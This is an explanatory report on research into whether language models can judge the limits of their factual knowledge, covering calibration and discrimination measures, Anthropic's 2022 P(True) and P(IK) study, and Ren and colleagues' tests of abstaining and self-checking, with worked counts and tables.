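# Whether language models know the limits of their factual knowledge: judgement before, during and after answering

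## The question and how it is tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions correctly and many others wrongly, and the wrong answers usually read as fluently as the right ones. Since about 2022, researchers have tested whether a model can judge which questions it answers correctly. They ask the model whether it can answer a question before it tries, grade its answer, and ask it afterwards whether the answer was right. If these judgements match the model's actual record, users can accept the answers that come with high confidence and look up the rest. Unreliable judgements may be worse than none, because they can make wrong answers more convincing.

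Most of these experiments use closed-book question answering. The model gets only the question and has to answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search.

### Answering from memory

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well, but it doesn't give the model a table of verified facts. Given "The capital of France is", the model passes the text through a stack of processing layers and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" gets by far the highest probability because it appears with that phrase so often in the training text. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Each layer also produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers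 can record and alter.

This procedure does not stop when a fact is missing. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes it as predicting plausible continuations, which need not be true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used a simplified mathematical setting to estimate how often errors should result. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model fresh from next-token training should err at least about as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capitals wrong because capitals appear so often in the text. The result applies before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. An assistant could in principle learn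 to decline, but often it doesn't. *Why language models hallucinate* reports a test that asked an open-source model three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, with an instruction to reply only if it knew. The model gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### The knowledge boundary

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from memory and those it cannot. Researchers find this line less sharp than the name suggests, partly because a model may miss a fact under one wording of a question and produce it under another. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore counted such prompt-sensitive facts as knowledge too, and wrote an algorithm to search for the best prompt for each fact. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language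 Models* (2024), defines these categories using a probability threshold. A fact is firmly known if the model gives the right answer a probability above the threshold under every wording tested, prompt-sensitive if only some wordings succeed, and unknown to that model if none do.

Chance also blurs the line between what a model knows and what it doesn't, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, eight times each in Arabic and in English. They labelled a fact "known" if at least three quarters of the usable answers were right, "weak" if at least a quarter were, and "unknown" below that. When they repeated the sampling on the same model, 98.9% of the unknown labels held, but only 59.6% of the weak ones.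 So a large set of facts stays beyond a model's knowledge, while on weakly known facts the result of a single try is partly luck. An experiment that asks each question once will mistake some of that luck for bad judgement.

A test must also separate questions that a particular model cannot answer from questions that nobody can, such as who will win an election fifty years from now or when someone who never disclosed their birthday was born. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how models decline to answer, defines answerability as a property of the question alone, whereas confidence depends on the model and its answer. The difference affects what a test can show, because a model might learn to decline unanswerable questions from their wording. Many of them ask about the future or rest on a confused premise. A question about a minor footballer's birth year gives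 no such clue, since its wording is the same whether or not the model has learned the date. The experiments that follow therefore mostly use questions with known answers.

### Why "I don't know" is a different result from a wrong answer

Wen and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Under ordinary accuracy, an abstention and a wrong answer both score zero. The difference matters to the person asking, who knows to look elsewhere after an abstention but not after a confident error. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

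How much worse an error is than an abstention depends on the stakes. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) from answering. This is above zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The model should therefore always guess when there is no penalty, answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is 1, and answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right when the penalty is 3.

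Whether a model abstains depends on both its estimate of the chance of being right and its threshold for answering, so abstention doesn't directly measure what the model knows. A model can estimate that chance well and still answer too often because its threshold is too low.

### Before, during and after

*Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the question into what a model does before, during and after answering, a division that also suits most later work. In the middle stage, which is the simplest, the model answers and the researcher compares its answer with a list of accepted ones. The measure is often exact match, the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to an accepted one. In the last stage, the after-answer judgement, the model sees the question with its own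 answer and gives a verdict of true or false, or a percentage.

"Before" is where papers diverge, because the word covers three different tests.

In a forecast, the model says whether it could answer and gives no answer at all. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" and read off the probabilities of the two possible replies. Their score is

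$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. They then compare it with the answer the model gives when it has to produce one. A "yes" followed by a wrong answer they call an illusion, and a "no" where the answer would have been right, an omission.

Other experiments ask for a single reply, which is a short answer if the model has one and "unknown" otherwise. The judgement may not come before the answer in this design, because the model's layers may already have retrieved a candidate answer by the time it produces the first token. The design also records no answer when the model abstains. To learn whether the model was right to abstain, researchers have to ask the question again without allowing "unknown" and check the answer.

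The remaining test examines the model's activations instead of asking it about its knowledge. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations at the last token of the question, before any output, then let the model answer and graded the result. They averaged the activations separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction, measured from the midpoint of the two averages. A direction found on trivia questions also helped predict success on questions about which country a city is in or when a person was born, but it failed on mathematical word problems.

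"Before" is harder to define for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Fu and colleagues had one model solve mathematics problems and asked it, at successive points in its solution, whether it could solve the problem. The scores moved towards 0 or 1 as the text grew. But the curve they report tracks the model's final yes or no without taking correctness into account, so it shows that the model became more decisive, not whether its judgement improved.

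### Confidence signals, probes and steering

Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked, as a number ("73%") or in words ("probably"). Papers often call it verbal or verbalized confidence.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to its output, not from the confidence it states. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probability of the chosen option letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to one. For a free answer, researchers often take the average probability of the answer's tokens. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) point out in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that this measure is rougher, since it also reflects how predictable the phrasing is. Some researchers instead ask the same question repeatedly, for example ten times, and measure agreement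 as the share of replies that match the most common one. These signals may refer to different answers. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, used a separate prompt to collect stated confidence, and notes that the model can pick a different option under it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the upcoming answer will be right. The direction in *No Answer Needed* is the simplest kind of probe. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that whether the model uses it is a separate question.

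Activation steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations influences its behaviour. The researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the behaviour changes, for example whether the model abstains more often. If it does, and random directions of the same size don't produce the same change, the direction probably plays some causal part.

### Calibration and discrimination

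A hypothetical model must answer 100 questions, gets 60 right, and attaches a confidence to each answer. We want two quite different things from those confidence figures.

Calibration is the match between confidence and results: of the answers given at 80%, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the *n* answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

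$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is their accuracy and conf is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration. The score depends somewhat on how the answers are divided into bins. Grimbly uses 15 bins with equal numbers of answers, while *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width.

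Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The imaginary model is right 60% of the time. If it attaches 60% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, because confidence matches accuracy on average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If it instead attaches 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, its AUROC is 1, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Its ECE with ten equal-width bins is then about 0.39, because its average confidence is 98.6% and its accuracy is still 60%.

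The second fault is much easier to fix. Anyone with a set of graded answers can learn that this model's answers are wrong when it states "98%", and relabel the scale. Grimbly notes that no relabelling that preserves the order can raise the AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC partly because the percentages that models state are often badly scaled. The two measures can also move in opposite directions in real models. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 variants from five model families and found that instruction tuning, which trains a raw model to follow requests, generally improved the discrimination of token probabilities and sampled agreement but worsened their calibration.

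AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends on the questions asked. On one multiple-choice test, Grimbly found an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in African languages. Most of the gap disappeared when the English set was cut to its hardest questions so that accuracy matched. AUROC figures from different sets of questions are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

### Reading yes-or-no judgements

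Many experiments collect only a yes or a no from the model, and the same two ideas apply. Suppose the imaginary model chooses beforehand which of 100 questions to attempt. It abstains on 30, of which it would have missed 20. It is then made to answer all 100 questions and check its answers. It approves 80, of which 55 are right.

| Judgement | Of the 60 it gets right | Of the 40 it gets wrong | Total |
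|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts beforehand | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Abstains beforehand | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Approves afterwards | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Rejects afterwards | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The totals measure overconfidence. The model can answer 60 questions, attempts 70 and approves 80 answers, so it overestimates how many it can answer by 10 beforehand and by 20 afterwards.

The columns show discrimination, or how well the model's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. Before answering, the model attempts 83% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, a gap of 33 percentage points. Afterwards it approves 92% and 62.5%, a gap of 29. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is one half plus half the gap, which gives 0.67 before and 0.65 after. That difference is far too small to be meaningful with 100 questions. The model separates right from wrong answers about equally well both times,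 but gives more yes verdicts the second time. It also gives 70 correct verdicts each time, compared with 60 for a model that approves everything.

A report that gave only the approval rates would make the model look much worse at judging itself after the answer than before it. Matching totals can also mislead, because a model that abstained on 40 questions picked at random would attempt exactly 60 and show no overconfidence by this count, yet have no discrimination. Readers also cannot tell from the totals whether the two judgements fail on the same questions. The 20 wrong answers the model attempts and the 25 it approves could have anywhere from 5 to 20 in common, and finding the exact number requires a record of each question.

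### What "perceive" means here

Papers in this field often say that a model perceives its knowledge boundary, or is aware of it. This report uses both terms to mean a measurable match between the model's judgement and its performance, without implying anything about experience. Psychologists apply much the same measures to people. *How to measure metacognition* separates sensitivity, which corresponds to discrimination, from bias, the tendency to over- or underconfidence. Fu and colleagues add "functional" to the psychological term "feeling of knowing", and say that their training method neither reproduces nor confirms the human process.

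Researchers disagree about whether models assess themselves at all. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports the view that a text predictor has no real cognition to monitor and only copies patterns of self-assessment from its training text, but it also describes experiments in which models seem to make some use of their internal states. A good AUROC doesn't settle the question, because a model could achieve one by learning that it tends to get questions about minor footballers wrong, without detecting whether it knows the particular date. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues checked for something like this by training classifiers on the text of the questions alone, without the model's activations. The best of these did slightly better than the probe on the trivia questions used for training, but the classifiers did clearly worse on questions about cities and birth years.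 This suggests that the activations contain some information about the model's own knowledge that the question's wording does not.

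## Anthropic's 2022 study of models predicting and checking their answers

In July 2022, the AI company Anthropic published the first large test of both judgements. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could check an answer it had just given, and whether it could be trained to predict, from the question alone, if it would answer correctly. They called the model's estimate that its given answer was correct P(True), and its estimate that it would answer correctly P(IK), short for "I know".

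The researchers studied four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All four were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The tests included trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory. They also included arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8k), passages with a missing word (LAMBADA) and programming tasks. Results on these show whether a judgement learned on trivia also works on tasks that don't test factual memory.

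### Starting from multiple choice

Before asking models about their own answers, the researchers tested whether the models' token probabilities were calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, so the model only had to produce a letter. In this format, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt began with five solved examples (few-shot prompting).

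Calibration was much better with lettered options than in BIG-bench's default layout, where the model has to write out its chosen option in full. With letters, a single token stands for each option, so the probability can't spread over several wordings of the same answer.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Even the largest model picked that option too rarely, and showing the models twenty solved examples didn't help. This was a bad sign for self-knowledge, because choosing "none of the above" requires judging each option on its own, while an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires ranking them.

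The researchers then simplified the question by showing the model one proposed answer and asking whether it was true or false. The largest model was again well calibrated on a mix of correct options and randomly chosen wrong ones from BIG-bench, except at probabilities near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### P(True): checking an answer already given

To measure P(True), the researchers apply the true-or-false format to the model's own answers. They give the model a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and sample an answer at temperature 1, which means drawing each token according to the model's unaltered probabilities. They then put the question and the answer into a new prompt, label the answer as a proposed one, and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The researchers also grade the answer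 and compare the grade with P(True).

The model doesn't state P(True) as a percentage, and the score doesn't depend on how predictable the answer's wording was. The basic prompt also doesn't identify the answer as the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues note that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from anyone else's. They describe P(True) as a question about the world, because the model is checking a claim that it happens to have produced.

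Models have more trouble checking their own answers than checking exam options, because a model's own wrong answers are ones it rated as plausible, while a random wrong option may be obviously wrong. To test this, the researchers had models of each size grade answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were easier to grade, whatever the size of the grader.

With a fixed prompt containing six hand-written examples, the largest model's scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones but were badly calibrated. Typical answers scored close to 50%, and nearly all its arithmetic answers, right or wrong, scored above 50%. With 20 examples from the same task, calibration became reasonable while AUROC changed much less, so the examples mainly corrected the scale of the scores and did little to improve how they ranked answers. Those 20 examples came from the test set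 itself. Good calibration therefore depended on having graded examples of the task, which someone with a one-off question won't have.

### Showing the model its other attempts

P(True) improved when the model could see several of its own answers to the same question. In one example, the prompt asked who was the third US president and listed five "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson (twice). It then asked whether "James Monroe" was correct.

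This helped considerably on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, and less on maths word problems and code, where answers are long. Combining the five attempts with 20 solved examples gave the best overall scores on every task.

A likely reason is that the model can use the list to judge its own uncertainty. If most of its attempts are Jefferson and only one is Monroe, Monroe is probably a mistake. When the researchers sampled 200 answers per question on TriviaQA, the largest model's answers varied less on questions it got right than on questions it got wrong. This pattern did not hold for code, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. Some of the gain in P(True) may therefore come from the repeated sampling, which a program that simply counts matching answers could also use.

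### Whether larger models judge themselves better

Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. In their most practical comparison, they measured accuracy on only the answers with P(True) above 50%. It was well above the model's overall accuracy, and the gap grew with model size. They took this as a sign that the ability to verify answers improves faster than the ability to produce them.

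The widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can widen even if larger models are no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose models of every size approve 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. If a small model gets 10% of questions right, about 18% of the answers it approves will be right, which is 8 percentage points above its overall accuracy. If a large model gets 50% right, the figure is 67%, or 17 points above. The gap doubles only because the large model gets more questions right to begin with.

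AUROC gives the claim better support, since it doesn't rise just because a model gets more questions right. It rose with the size of the grader, both when models of different sizes graded one another's answers and when each model graded its own. Larger models had a harder job grading their own answers, because their wrong answers were more plausible, but they were enough better at grading to make up for it.

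Later studies disagree about how general this trend is. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports, from limited data, that larger models usually assess themselves better. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) repeated the P(True) test on five newer models and found no steady improvement with size. On MMLU, a 3-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for OpenAI's much more accurate GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 led by 0.71 to 0.57. The five models came from different developers, so they differed in more than size. Anthropic's four models shared one design and training method, which makes the 2022 trend easier to attribute to size, but it was observed in only one model family.

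### P(IK): predicting success from the question

The researchers trained the models to judge, before answering, whether they knew the answer to a question. To estimate how likely a model was to get each question right, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and graded them all. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data.

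The copies are a simple way to teach a probability using yes-or-no labels. If *q* is the share of sampled answers that were right and *p* is the model's prediction, the average training loss for the question is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For a question with 20 right answers out of 30, training pushes the prediction towards 67%.

The researchers produced the prediction, P(IK), by adding a small output layer called a value head, which turns the activations at the last token of the question into a number between 0 and 1. They then trained the whole model along with this layer, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged. Accurate predictions therefore show that a model can learn to predict its own results, but the information may not have been easy to read from its activations before this training.

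The researchers also tried training the model to state its confidence in words. They asked it "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and had it choose from 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They hoped this version would adapt to new tasks when given a few examples, but early experiments showed no large benefit, and they used the value head instead.

The method worked well on TriviaQA questions held back from training. The researchers counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right, and by that standard the largest model's AUROC was 0.864. The scores were also very well calibrated, though less so for the smallest models.

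Sampling gives a workable definition of "knowing", but it has odd cases. In one, which the researchers credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite (non-prime) whole number from 1 to 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about 75% of the time, so P(IK) should be about 75%, even though the model may know nothing about composite numbers. Random guesses are much less likely to be right on trivia questions, which have many possible wrong answers.

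### How far P(IK) carries over to other tasks

The researchers next tested the version trained only on trivia on the other tasks. For comparison, they trained another version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming together. Neither version was trained on GSM8k problems. Besides AUROC, they reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for known, 0 for unknown). Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

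| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

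The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems (AUROC 0.928) better than trivia questions. This may reflect the arithmetic problems themselves more than self-knowledge. They ranged from one-digit sums to five-digit additions and three-digit multiplications, so the length of the numbers indicates much of the difficulty. The model's probabilities were still inaccurate, with a Brier score more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic.

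The model did worst on LAMBADA, where its ranking was only a little better than chance and it gave low scores to almost everything, including passages it could complete. Its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than a constant guess of 50% would get. The trivia-only version was underconfident on most new tasks. Training on a wider range of tasks improved both the ranking and the Brier score on GSM8k, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on that task.

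Transfer generally improved with model size, with larger trivia-only versions reaching higher AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python, but the authors describe the generalization as partial. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found similar limits in newer models. So did Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, who trained ten models to predict their own accuracy for *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (2026).

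### What happens when the prompt contains the answer

The training questions came without supporting documents, and the researchers tested whether P(IK) would respond sensibly if they supplied one. They asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

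On average, P(IK) also rose when TriviaQA questions were given with their matching Wikipedia articles, which the researchers cut to 7,000 tokens where necessary. Shorter articles raised P(IK) more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The test only compared a relevant article with no article, so some of the rise may have come from having any related text in the prompt.

In a better-controlled test, the researchers gave the model parts of worked solutions to GSM8k maths problems as hints, and P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than good hints, although they still partly misled the model. Hints written for a different problem lowered the score. P(IK) therefore depended at least partly on the content of the hint, not just on the presence of extra text.

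When the prompt includes a document, P(IK) estimates whether the model can answer using that document, so the 18% score, given without the document, is the one that estimates whether the model can answer from memory.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model could predict its own success fairly well just by learning which questions are generally hard. To test whether models could also judge what they in particular knew, the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text, and trained each to predict its own results on TriviaQA. The two models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, so the useful cases were the 650 test questions that only model A got right and the 826 that only model B got right.

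Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only it could answer and 40.8% on those only model B could answer. Model B's averages were 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. Each model's average was therefore higher on its own questions, but by only 6 or 7 percentage points.

Even that difference might come from the training labels. Model A's predictor was trained on A's results, so it could have learned which topics A is weak on without using anything inside A. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that kept the labels the same and changed the model trained on them. When predicting B's results, a predictor trained from B had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for one trained from A. When predicting A's results, both had an AUROC of 0.863. The researchers called this "mixed but encouraging", which seems fair, but most of what P(IK) measured was evidently common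 to both models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reached a similar result with probes on three newer models. On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own activations predicted its success slightly better than the other model's did. They found no such advantage in mathematics.

### Why the title says "mostly"

Base models could rank their correct answers above their incorrect ones much more often than chance, and after training they could predict which trivia questions they would get right. But the scores were reliable as probabilities only under favourable conditions. P(True) needed examples from the same task, and P(IK) was poorly calibrated on tasks outside its training. The wording of the choices could also make a model's confidence less reliable, as happened when "none of the above" was an option.

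The study also can't show whether models judge themselves better before or after answering, because P(True) came from an unmodified model and scored individual answers, while P(IK) came from a specially trained model and scored questions. The models also had no option to abstain, so the experiments don't show whether a model would act on a low score.

Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. In a brief experiment, the researchers found that RLHF versions of their models looked badly miscalibrated, because this training concentrates probability on the replies that earn the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely corrected the miscalibration on three sets of questions. With two options, for example, a 95% preference becomes about 76%, and the preferred option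 stays the same. The researchers warned that heavier RLHF training might cause miscalibration that this adjustment can't fix. They didn't test P(True) or P(IK) on RLHF models.

Later research on chat models has confirmed this concern. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question and measured confidence as the share of those answers that agreed in meaning. Base models were well calibrated on this measure, but preference-trained models often weren't. Larger base models did no better than small ones, unlike in the 2022 multiple-choice tests. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, also found that the confidence chat models state predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

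Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledged that their tests couldn't separate the truth from what people commonly say. A base model learns by imitating human writing, so it may give a high P(True) to a widespread misconception. Their overall conclusion was still hopeful. A year later, Ren and colleagues tested models' judgements before and after answering and concluded nearly the opposite, that language models have "unwavering confidence" in their knowledge.

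## The 2023 experiment that tested abstaining, answering and checking together

Ren and colleagues reached that conclusion by testing all three stages on the same questions. They recorded whether a model abstained when it had the option, whether its answer was right when it had to give one, and whether it judged that answer correct afterwards. They used models as the developers released them, without the extra training that P(IK) needed.

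The study exists in two versions, and their figures differ. The first, from July 2023, covers two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (Davinci003), a late version of GPT-3, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The researchers ran both models in May and June 2023. Ren and colleagues published the final version in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. It covers Davinci003, ChatGPT, GPT-4, LLaMA2 and Mistral. It uses a newer release of ChatGPT, so "ChatGPT" means a different model in each version. These models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores are only of historical interest. The study is still useful for its design and for showing how easily such figures can mislead.

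The final version used 500 questions from each of three public datasets. Natural Questions consists of searches that people typed into Google, with answers from human annotators. TriviaQA is the trivia dataset used in the Anthropic study. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts, which makes them harder to answer from memory.

### The three prompts

In the answering prompt, the researchers ask for a very short answer, such as a year or a name, so that they can compare it with the accepted answers. They don't offer the option of abstaining. In the final version, the GPT models received a longer prompt than LLaMA2 and Mistral, so differences between the two groups may be partly due to the wording.

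In the before-answer prompt, the researchers ask the model to give a short answer if it can answer the question from its internal knowledge, and to reply "Unknown" if it can't. In the stricter 2023 wording, the model was asked whether it was "sure to accurately answer" the question.

For the after-answer prompt, the researchers showed the model the question with its own answer and asked whether it could judge if the answer was correct. It was told to reply "True" or "False" if it could, and "Unknown" if it couldn't. The researchers sorted the replies by keyword, counting "unknown" or "no answer" as giving up, "true" or "correct" as approval, and "false" or "incorrect" as rejection. In the final version they cut replies off at 20 tokens, which left the models no room to reason in writing.

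### The five measures of judgement

Exact match measures the answers themselves. For the judgements, Ren and colleagues defined five more measures:

- Give-up rate is the share of questions on which the model abstains.
- Right/G is the share of those given-up questions that the model gets right when it has to answer.
- Right/¬G is the share of the remaining questions, the ones it attempts, that it gets right.
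- Eval-Right is the share of all answers that the model approves afterwards.
- Eval-Acc is the share of all answers on which its verdict agrees with the grade.

The second and third measures both use the answers from the answering prompt, as Davinci003's 2023 results on Natural Questions confirm. The model gave up on 27.17% of the questions and would have been right on 13.56% of those. It attempted the other 72.83% and was right on 31.15% of them. Together, the correct answers make up 26.37% of all questions, which equals the model's overall exact match score.

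The table gives the closed-book results from the 2023 version as percentages, followed by ChatGPT's results on Natural Questions in the final version.

| Questions | Model | Exact match | Give-up rate | Right/G | Right/¬G | Eval-Right | Eval-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Davinci003 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 13.6 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 46.9 |
| Natural Questions | ChatGPT | 30.9 | 32.1 | 14.6 | 38.7 | 87.1 | 36.9 |
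| TriviaQA | Davinci003 | 69.6 | 5.7 | 36.6 | 71.5 | 87.9 | 72.1 |
| TriviaQA | ChatGPT | 74.8 | 12.0 | 44.0 | 79.0 | 92.6 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | Davinci003 | 16.6 | 35.8 | 8.3 | 21.2 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| HotpotQA | ChatGPT | 17.8 | 66.3 | 9.8 | 33.6 | 55.2 | 33.1 |
| Natural Questions (final version) | ChatGPT | 33.4 | 57.4 | 26.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 | 43.4 |

In every row, the model did better on the questions it attempted than on those it gave up, so abstention carried some information. It also approved far more answers than it got right. On Natural Questions in 2023, ChatGPT's verdicts on its own answers agreed with the grades only 37% of the time, whereas rejecting every answer would have agreed 69% of the time.

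### Rebuilding the counts

The published percentages don't show discrimination directly, but we can use them to recover the underlying counts, at least approximately. ChatGPT's results on Natural Questions in the final version are a good example.

Judging before it answered, ChatGPT gave up on 287 of the 500 questions, but got 76 of those right when made to answer. It attempted the other 213 and got 91 right. By the exact-match standard, it could therefore answer 167 questions, and it attempted 91 of them. It also attempted 122 of the 333 it could not answer.

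The after-answer counts need an assumption, namely that every verdict was "True" or "False". Let *E* be the number of answers the model approved, *A* the number of verdicts that agreed with the grade, and *W* the number of wrong answers. If *a* is the number of right answers it approved, it approved *E* − *a* wrong ones and rejected *W* − (*E* − *a*). The verdicts that agree with the grade are the approved right answers and the rejected wrong ones, so

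$$A = a + W - (E - a), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{A + E - W}{2}$$

ChatGPT approved 422 answers, and 217 of its verdicts matched the grade. This gives *a* = (217 + 422 − 333) / 2 = 153. These counts are calculated from the published percentages, and Ren and colleagues do not report them.

| ChatGPT's judgement | Of the 167 it got right | Of the 333 it got wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
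| Attempted beforehand | 91 | 122 | 213 |
| Gave up beforehand | 76 | 211 | 287 |
| Approved afterwards | 153 | 269 | 422 |
| Rejected afterwards | 14 | 64 | 78 |

When deciding whether to answer, ChatGPT attempted 54% of the questions it could answer and 37% of those it could not, a gap of 18 percentage points. When checking its answers afterwards, it approved 92% of the right ones and 81% of the wrong ones, a gap of 11 points. These gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.59 and 0.55. ChatGPT's decisions to abstain were therefore a weak guide to which questions it could answer, and its checks were an even weaker guide to which answers were right.

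Both judgements are weak, but it is less certain which is weaker. With 500 questions, the 7-point difference between the gaps could be chance. The assumption can also make the after-answer check look worse than it was, because any "Unknown" verdict on a wrong answer would mean that the model had approved more right answers and fewer wrong ones than calculated. Sixteen such verdicts would make the two gaps equal.

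The 2023 results are useful here because they come from many more questions. The next table shows the gap between right and wrong answers for each model, calculated in the same way.

| Questions (2023 version) | Model | Gap in attempts, before answering | Gap in approvals, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Davinci003 | 18 points | 18 points |
| Natural Questions | ChatGPT | 24 points | 2 points |
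| TriviaQA | Davinci003 | 9 points | 17 points |
| TriviaQA | ChatGPT | 20 points | 16 points |
| HotpotQA | Davinci003 | 21 points | 19 points |
| HotpotQA | ChatGPT | 36 points | cannot be recovered |

On Natural Questions, the 2023 ChatGPT was clearly worse at checking its answers than at choosing which questions to attempt. Even if it had approved all its right answers, the gap would have been at most 19 points after answering, compared with 24 before. But Davinci003 did both equally well on the same questions, and on TriviaQA it was better at checking.

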